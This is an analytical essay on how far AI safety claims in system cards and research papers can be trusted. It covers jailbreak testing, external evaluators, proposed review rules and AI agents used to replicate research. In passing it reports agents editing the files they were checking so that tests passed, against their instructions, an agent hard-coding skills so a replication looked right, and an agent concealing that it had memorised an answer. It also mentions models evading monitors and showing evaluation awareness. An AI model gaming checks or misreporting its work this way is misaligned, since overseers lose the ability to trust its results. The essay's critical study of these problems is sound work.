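Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, makes a typical claim about jailbreaks: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 made much the same claim three weeks earlier.

The value of a statement that testers found no critical jailbreaks depends on what counts as critical and how hard they looked. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, which improves their odds. So finding none after a weekend of testing is weaker evidence than finding none after six months.

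Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 (June 2026) describes breaking the model's cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, but doesn't specify for whom or with what budget. An estimated cost in dollars, like those FAR.AI gives for its leaderboard, would at least give outsiders something to check.

Filters on inputs and outputs can also increase jailbreak resistance by blocking harmless requests along with harmful ones. Anthropic writes that it chose a temporarily wider safety margin for Opus 5.5 while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. That is a sensible precaution, but a robustness claim should include a false alarm rate, because a filter that blocked everything would also stop every jailbreak.

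When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. This result is consistent with the reassuring claim, but it means the claim is mostly about the safeguards and would not carry over to a setting where they are missing or switched off.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests taken from real use and from human testers who tried to break it. OpenAI called this a Pareto improvement, meaning that the model handled unsafe requests better and also refused fewer harmless ones. Reporting both results addresses the objection about filters. For GPT-6.2, according to the highlights Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests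 in response. He credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

Companies have little to gain by inventing bad news, so admissions like these are among the more believable statements in any card. Anthropic also made one in its Fable 5.1 card, when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

| Claim | What an exact repeat would need | What outsiders can do without it |
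|---|---|---|
| 43% of audit transcripts show awareness that affects a choice (Mythos 5.2) | Activations, transcripts, interpretability tools and the judge | Test whether mentioning a test changes behaviour |
| No critical-severity jailbreak found (Opus 5.5) | The definition of "critical" and a record of the search | Refute it with one example, but not confirm it |
| Safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests (GPT-6 Astra) | The private requests, the judge and both models | Compare the models on other requests |
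| Better at evading monitors in some tests (GPT-6.2 Astra) | The test environments, the monitor and the full reasoning | Build similar tests, if they can see the reasoning |

### How quickly methods and corrections reach a card

Souly and colleagues posted the StrongREJECT jailbreak test in February 2024. OpenAI reported results on it that September in the system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, before the paper had appeared at a conference. The outside checks described earlier date from 2026. StrongREJECT was still a better choice than keyword matching, but companies can start using a method in their safety reports well before anyone else has looked for its weaknesses.

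Cards can also be corrected quickly, and in this respect they do better than conference papers. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June and a list of changes on 11 June. Most were small, such as replacing "Mythos" with "Fable" in figures. In the change log for its earlier Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected how it had reported the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research.

OpenAI made a more substantial change to the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September, six days after publication. According to the change log, it clarified which alignment tests it had constructed after training, since a model may pass a test because the test resembles its training material. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It gave no reason for the change in the log, so we don't know whether it was responding to critics. People who read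 the card before the change got a stronger impression than OpenAI was later willing to support.

### What companies leave out

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes model cards as a place for essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. According to its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind publishes the full results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

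Some models are released without a card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were forthcoming. That may well have been true, but for those weeks people were using a model whose safety claims no one outside Google could read.

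The best-known attempt to measure disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers. In the 2025 edition, companies scored 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 a year earlier. The index covers everything from training data to what happens after release, so the average does not reflect safety evaluations alone. It also measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is correct. A company could get full credit for describing a keyword-matching judge in detail, even if the success rate it reports is meaningless.

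*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the cards are. Simula's researchers did not test the models.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some things. A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish, requests from real users are private, a test set loses its value once it ends up in training data, and details of a filter may help people get around it. But I can't see how any of this applies to the number of attempts, the instructions for the judge's scale, the exact model version or the rate of false alarms. In the earlier cases, those details most often determined what a number meant. Companies can also show sensitive material to a few people without publishing it, as the next section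 discusses.

Model and system cards also often omit the threshold at which a result would change the safety decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next level of biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have led to the opposite decision.

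### Who checks from outside

AISI, a government body, contributed evaluations of alignment and monitorability to the GPT-6 Astra card, and the research organisation Apollo Research contributed evaluations of alignment. AISI's separately published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built without any deliberate route in. Both Astra models solved it. AISI ran these tests with the cyber safeguards disabled and notes that the results do not reflect performance in public use. The results are good evidence of the models' capabilities, but they do not show whether the safeguards hold.

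METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested several of Anthropic's models before release, mainly to see how far they can speed up or take over AI research. In September, METR (2026) described its evidence on Mythos 5.1, which was mainly background information on earlier models and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model, with the model's reasoning visible.

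The terms of an evaluation matter as much as the tests. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, which removes one obvious conflict of interest. It drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR (2026) describes the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2 in November. METR can refuse to sign off, which gives it some leverage, but readers can't see what was edited, and an evaluator that depends on a company for future access has a reason not to be difficult. To its credit, METR states these terms at the top of the page.

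Anthropic also publishes longer documents that argue for an overall judgement of risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Reviewers can challenge such an argument one step at a time, which is harder to do with a list of scores. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught mistakes but is not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

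### When an outside estimate strains a developer's claim

In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR then did a separate assessment with much more internal information and published it on 5 November. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3.

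Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that it did not cross the company's threshold for this kind of risk. Mowshowitz strongly objects to that decision. METR's estimate of 1.9 is below 2, so it does not strictly contradict Anthropic. But an estimate that close to 2, with a range that extends well past it, can't support much confidence that the model is still below that level. The earlier statement was about a different model, and part of the problem with it is that "sustained" is open to interpretation.

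The METR summary in the Mythos 5.2 card did not reflect any of this. The card accurately reproduced METR's outside view, but that view was based on observations from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the card came out. METR refers readers to the newer assessment for its broader understanding.

### Regulators

Regulators can compel companies to provide evidence that METR or AISI would have to request. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, can require companies to hand over records and testify. If a company stated that nobody had found a critical jailbreak, the FTC could use these powers to find out how many attempts had been made.

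A safety claim can be useless without being deceptive. For example, "We have not found evidence" can be true even if nobody looked very hard. Legal scrutiny might push companies to keep better records of their tests, or to write vaguer claims that no one can prove false.

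## Review rules that could make findings more reliable

Conferences decide what a paper must contain before they publish it, though they can't demand a company's records as a regulator can. Researchers have proposed several rules that conferences could adopt. Hardly anyone has tried these rules, so the best available test is whether a rule would have caught the errors that critics later found.

### A place for refutations

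*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the main conferences review and publish critiques of earlier papers. NeurIPS published the paper in its 2025 proceedings. A critique would need to give evidence, which reviewers can check, that a central part of an influential paper is wrong. Reviewers would reject complaints about small details or missing credit. The original authors could reply during review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

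The link may be the most useful part, because readers of an original paper seldom hear of later critiques. One critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples, published in a respected online journal, has about 2% as many citations as the original. Other problems never reach a journal. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who noticed that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this, and the finding stayed on Twitter.

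The track would accept critiques as well as failed reproductions, because a result can reproduce perfectly and still mislead. Several papers predicted that generative models would degrade rapidly if trained on the output of earlier models. This was true if each new model learned only from its predecessor's output, as the papers assumed, but the degradation mostly disappeared when the training data still included real data. The paper on translation jailbreaks has a similar problem, so the track could have published the critique of it. But a critic can do little about a claim that is too vague to be wrong. Carlini complained that InstaHide, a privacy method, came without a definition of "private", so no attack could count as breaking it.

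Such a track would take up reviewers' already scarce time, and the critiques could be wrong. The critics of the defence Fort co-designed later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. If a conference had linked their first version to the defence paper, it would have given those errors official backing. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this risk and suggest stricter review, with several rounds of replies.

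Another objection is that important refutations already get published, as the study by Athalye and colleagues was at ICML. The track would therefore help most with smaller corrections. But reviewers would judge a critique partly by how much it changes the field's beliefs, and correcting a wrong alarm threshold in the code for a deception probe might well not meet that criterion. The evidence that a track would help is also mostly anecdotal, by the proposal's own account.

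NeurIPS has since partly done this. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, long the main venue for reproducibility studies, would be an experimental official track at the 2026 conference. The call covers whether published claims reproduce, replicate and generalise, so successful replications are eligible too. A paper that accepts a result but disputes its meaning fits the call less clearly.

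### Listing each safety claim and who may check it

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would apply before publication, because others may already rely on a published claim by the time it is refuted. The rule covers papers arguing that a highly capable model is safe enough, below some danger threshold or adequately protected. A test score alone doesn't count unless the paper uses it to support such a conclusion. A model is in scope if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the paper reports tests of certain dangerous abilities.

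Authors would list every such claim in an inventory, along with the version of the model they tested, the test conditions, which safeguards were on and what remains uncertain. They would also choose one of three levels of disclosure. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B. Its main claim, based on 2,400 test prompts, is that the model stays below a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows what would happen to this claim at each level.

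| Level | What the authors hand over | Who can check the claim | What the paper may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, grading rules and exact model version | Anyone | The model is below the threshold |
| Controlled | The same material in confidence, plus a public summary | A panel of five to seven people | The same, with the panel's caveats |
| Restricted | Only the reasons why nobody outside can see the material | Nobody outside | The authors ran the test, as background information |

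The invented authors choose controlled disclosure over the default of public release because these prompts could help someone build a weapon. The panel accepts the claim with three caveats. The automated judge disagreed with the human majority on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the authors did not test the model as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model's awareness of being tested had affected the result. An ordinary paper might not report any of this.

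The proposed checklist requires confidence intervals for every number, but these would not account for the judge's errors. With 2,400 prompts, they would show a sampling error of at most about two percentage points either way.

The invented panel does not mention another flaw in the example. The paper's title credits refusal training with keeping the model below the threshold, but the tested version had its refusals relaxed and its safeguards off. If that version stays below the threshold, refusal training is not the reason. The inventory at least includes both the title's claim and the test conditions, so a careful reader can compare them.

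Most authors would spend a few minutes confirming that the rule doesn't apply to them, and the rest might spend several hours on the inventory. The panel would take 40 to 60 hours of work per paper, so the pilot would include at most five papers per conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with the inventory alone and add the panel in the second year.

The main objection is that companies don't need NeurIPS. They made the claims examined in the previous section in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most significant technical work because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be true of new methods, but a company that wants to release a model next week will not wait months for reviewers, so the rule would miss many of the claims that matter most. The rules on conflicts of interest cover funding, shares, family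 and joint papers, but omit an evaluator's dependence on a company for future access to its models.

STREAM, published by McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, is a standard for reporting evaluations transparently in companies' own model reports, starting with chemical and biological risks. The claim inventory follows a similar approach. A reporting standard can make it obvious that a company left out the number of attempts or the judge's instructions, but it can't show that the reported result is right, and a company may not follow it.

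No major conference appears to have adopted the inventory or the three levels by December 2026. Outside conferences, Anthropic's April 2026 policy commits the company to something like controlled disclosure, in which external reviewers receive private versions of its risk reports.

### Assumptions and baselines in interpretability

Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a dedicated section on causal assumptions. They would like authors to state what must be true for an experiment to show a cause. This would take perhaps a page and give reviewers specific assumptions to question.

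Limitations sections risk becoming routine, written without anyone testing the limitations they describe. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine substantively discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its central claim.

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared auditing guidelines. They propose a public platform where researchers could post critiques, failed attempts and partial results, and debate good practice. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which claims were in doubt if an experiment failed. Their first guidelines are quite general. The table compares three of them with cases from earlier sections.

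| Guideline | An error it would probably catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method on a null baseline, such as a random model | Interpretability scores that are just as high for random networks | An unfair comparison with a real competitor, such as a probe that sees only the last word |
| Follow up a probe with a causal test | A probe that reads information the model doesn't use | A patch that works only by opening an unused pathway |
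| Try several kinds of prompt | A "Redefine" prompt that encourages the model to copy | A bias in all the prompts, such as product names that contain the answer |

They also mention a stricter test for circuits, which requires every component to be necessary. If F measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, then removing any component k from circuit C should make the match worse:

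F(C without k) > F(C)

This would expose a circuit padded with irrelevant parts, but probably not the pruned circuit that performed a nonsense task, because pruning tends to keep only the parts the circuit needs.

Mandatory baselines are the rule with the strongest case. Random baselines exposed weak evidence for both unsupervised probes and sparse autoencoders, and they often require little more than rerunning the same code with random weights. Outside interpretability, a paper on training models with better privacy won an ICML award in 2022, and critics then showed that its method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline.

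But it is easier for a conference to require a baseline than to ensure that the baseline is good. The training method that beat a badly tuned competitor would have satisfied the rule, so reviewers would also have to ask whether the authors put as much effort into the baseline as into their own method.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist may make a study look more rigorous than it is, and that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it. Their platform would also need many active contributors. No major venue seems to use the platform or have a general rule on baselines or causal assumptions.

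### Commissioning someone to break the claim

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research. The most demanding would require authors to commission at least one independent, hostile replication of any major safety claim. Another would have the critics' report published alongside the paper.

A hostile replication can catch errors that a reviewer would miss by reading the paper, such as a bug in one line of test code or an attack too weak to find anything. Critics of image defences have run such replications informally for years, and their results are the best evidence that the method works. It would also take more work than any other proposal. The same few people ran many of those tests, and a rule covering every major claim would need far more people.

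Authors who commission and pay their own critics have a reason to pick lenient ones, so a conference or funder would be better placed to choose them. A team that submits to the process also loses time while its competitors publish. Navaie recognises this disadvantage and looks for ways institutions could remove it.

Raters tested the code by scoring eight alignment papers against it, and they agreed well (kappa 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). That shows people can apply the code consistently, but not that papers with high scores hold up better. In the separate pilot of ten papers, all four on red-teaming or robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, while none of the six on interpretability or training from human feedback did. This suggests that worst-case testing is already normal in red-teaming and robustness research, although the sample is tiny.

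### What written guidance did for robustness research

Robustness research is a rare case where we can see what happened after a field wrote down good rules. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explained in 2019 how to test a defence properly, and designers widely adopted adaptive attacks. Yet in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they chose.

Some of those papers may have come too early to benefit from the guidance, but the two defence papers that a leading security conference accepted in 2023 and 2024 did not. Both reported mathematically impossible accuracy figures. One of the simple checks that Athalye and colleagues had listed in 2018 would have been enough to alert the reviewers to a problem, but they either didn't know it or didn't apply it.

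The guidance may have done more good than this record shows, because nobody can count the defences that designers tested properly, found useless and never submitted. But the guidance didn't stop badly tested work from passing review.

Standard tests worked better. On the RobustBench leaderboard, designers can't raise their score by choosing a weak attack. The 2022 check that counts how many planted adversarial examples an attack finds is also useful, because even a non-expert reviewer can understand a very low count.

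This experience suggests that requiring a result someone else can check works better than asking authors to describe their work. The claim inventory and the section on causal assumptions depend on a competent, attentive reader, just as the 2019 guidance did. Requiring a random baseline is harder to evade. The equivalent for jailbreak papers would be a compulsory comparison with the unaltered request, using the same judge and number of attempts.

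### AI agents as replicators

All these proposals need people with time to check other people's work. AI agents could do some of this work, as they did when they rebuilt 30 jailbreaks for *Jailbreak Foundry*. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects it evaluated and people produced the other ten, so its results are better evidence about automated research than about the published literature.

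In MechEvalAgent, one agent re-runs the project without access to the report, so it can't copy the numbers. A second agent compares the new results with the originals. Others check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence and whether the findings carry over to new models or data. Each works through a list of yes-or-no questions.

Human experts used the same lists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It was also much faster than the experts, taking under half an hour for most agent-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones. It found that one human-written project was missing the code for several reported experiments.

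The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. Agents that could only read the report, or could read the code without running it, agreed about 45% of the time on average. Conference reviewers usually work under the same restrictions as those agents, but the result doesn't show that people would do as badly.

The 51 extra failures warrant some caution because MechEvalAgent evaluated every project three times and recorded a failure if any run did, while only one person read each project. Some disagreements were about style, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as a fault. The experts who gave the system's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5 were three of the paper's own authors.

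The experts also noticed things the agents overlooked. In one project, the report presented a neuron's effect as a result for all the tasks, although it came from a single translation task. In early runs, the agents occasionally edited the files they were supposed to be checking so that a test would pass, even though their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues had to restrict the agents' access to the files.

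### Training an agent to replicate

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, Faraday, specifically to replicate research. Faraday is a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding model. For each task, it gets a paper with one results figure removed. It has an hour and limited computing power to redo the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary, and produce the missing figure. Another model, which can see the original figure, scores the attempt.

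Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training. The papers come from machine learning in general and its uses in science, so Faraday's record on interpretability or jailbreak research is unknown.

The other agents' attempts show how an automated replication can go wrong while appearing to succeed. One figure was supposed to test whether a game-playing agent can apply learned skills to new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude wrote a library of skills by hand and included the ones needed for the new tasks, so the figure could look right without testing this. Faraday had its agent learn the skills first.

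The scores are only a rough guide to quality. On tasks where two automated judges disagreed, the ranking used to train Faraday had a correlation of 0.19 with human experts' rankings. The experts didn't agree closely with each other either (0.30).

Faraday also failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues are confident were sound, and they explicitly do not treat its failures as evidence against the original papers. Until someone measures how often Faraday fails on sound papers and how often it fails on unsound ones, a failure is weak evidence about whether a finding holds up.

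Its training creates a bias in the opposite direction, toward finding what the paper found. The training score is the average of five ratings, two of which measure how closely the new figure matches the original and how well it supports the paper's claim. If the claim is false, an agent that does everything right and reports that the effect isn't there could get full marks on the other three ratings and zero on these two, for a score of 0.6.

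This hardly mattered for well-known papers whose results are probably right. Falck and colleagues note that a larger set would include results that do not replicate, and would need judges that recognise this and agents that report it honestly. Some of their extra tasks already resemble this case, because they rewrote papers to make a different claim, usually the opposite one. For example, one rewritten paper claims that a step in a popular training method is unnecessary, when the original found that it matters. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 rewritten tasks. If the original papers were right, a high score for supporting the opposite claim is worrying, but Falck and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the judge on such tasks.

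### When an agent already knows the answer

An agent can also appear to replicate a famous result by remembering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each one does. The agent could design its own experiments, including activation patching, and its explanations often matched the published ones.

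The researchers then asked Claude about the circuit for the two-name task without giving it any data. Claude listed the circuit's attention heads by number and described the role of each. It had never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and its answers contained mistakes. Someone who read only Claude's report would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the answer.

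To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent's accuracy dropped substantially once α exceeded 0.7. Reciting the published answer would have kept accuracy the same at every α, so the agent was using the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy barely changed. The agent may have recognised the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. Even an agent that remembers an answer might abandon it when the data become nonsense.

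Even if an agent isn't recalling the published answer, matching it doesn't prove that the agent's explanation is good. One paper described an attention head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, and when the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous word (or word fragment) in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the paper's answer would have penalized it for noticing this discrepancy.

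Haklay and colleagues therefore suggest a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how well proposed groups of heads fit together, from −1 to 1. Across five circuits, the human researchers' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. Both the researchers and the agent had found some real structure, though the test doesn't check their explanations of what the heads do.

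### Which checks agents can do

Agents can already help reproduce findings by re-running code, finding missing files and rebuilding a method from its description. A successful reproduction is good evidence if someone confirms that the agent ran the experiment and didn't recall or hard-code the result. A failed reproduction is mainly a reason for a person to look more closely.

Generalisation tests partly suit agents, because most of the work is repeating a method on more models or prompts. But agents may choose tests that are too easy, so people should decide in advance what would count as success. MechEvalAgent, for example, sometimes checked only whether the early layers of a new model had roughly the same function, which the human experts thought was not enough.

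Agents are least reliable at judging validity, although they can help with it. They are good at spotting contradictions within a project. MechEvalAgent, for instance, flagged a report that claimed strong support for a circuit that had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Agents can also run a random baseline when asked. Checking whether a measurement captures what a paper claims is harder to do by running code. For example, most of the rebuilt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry* inherited any mistakes the original judges made.
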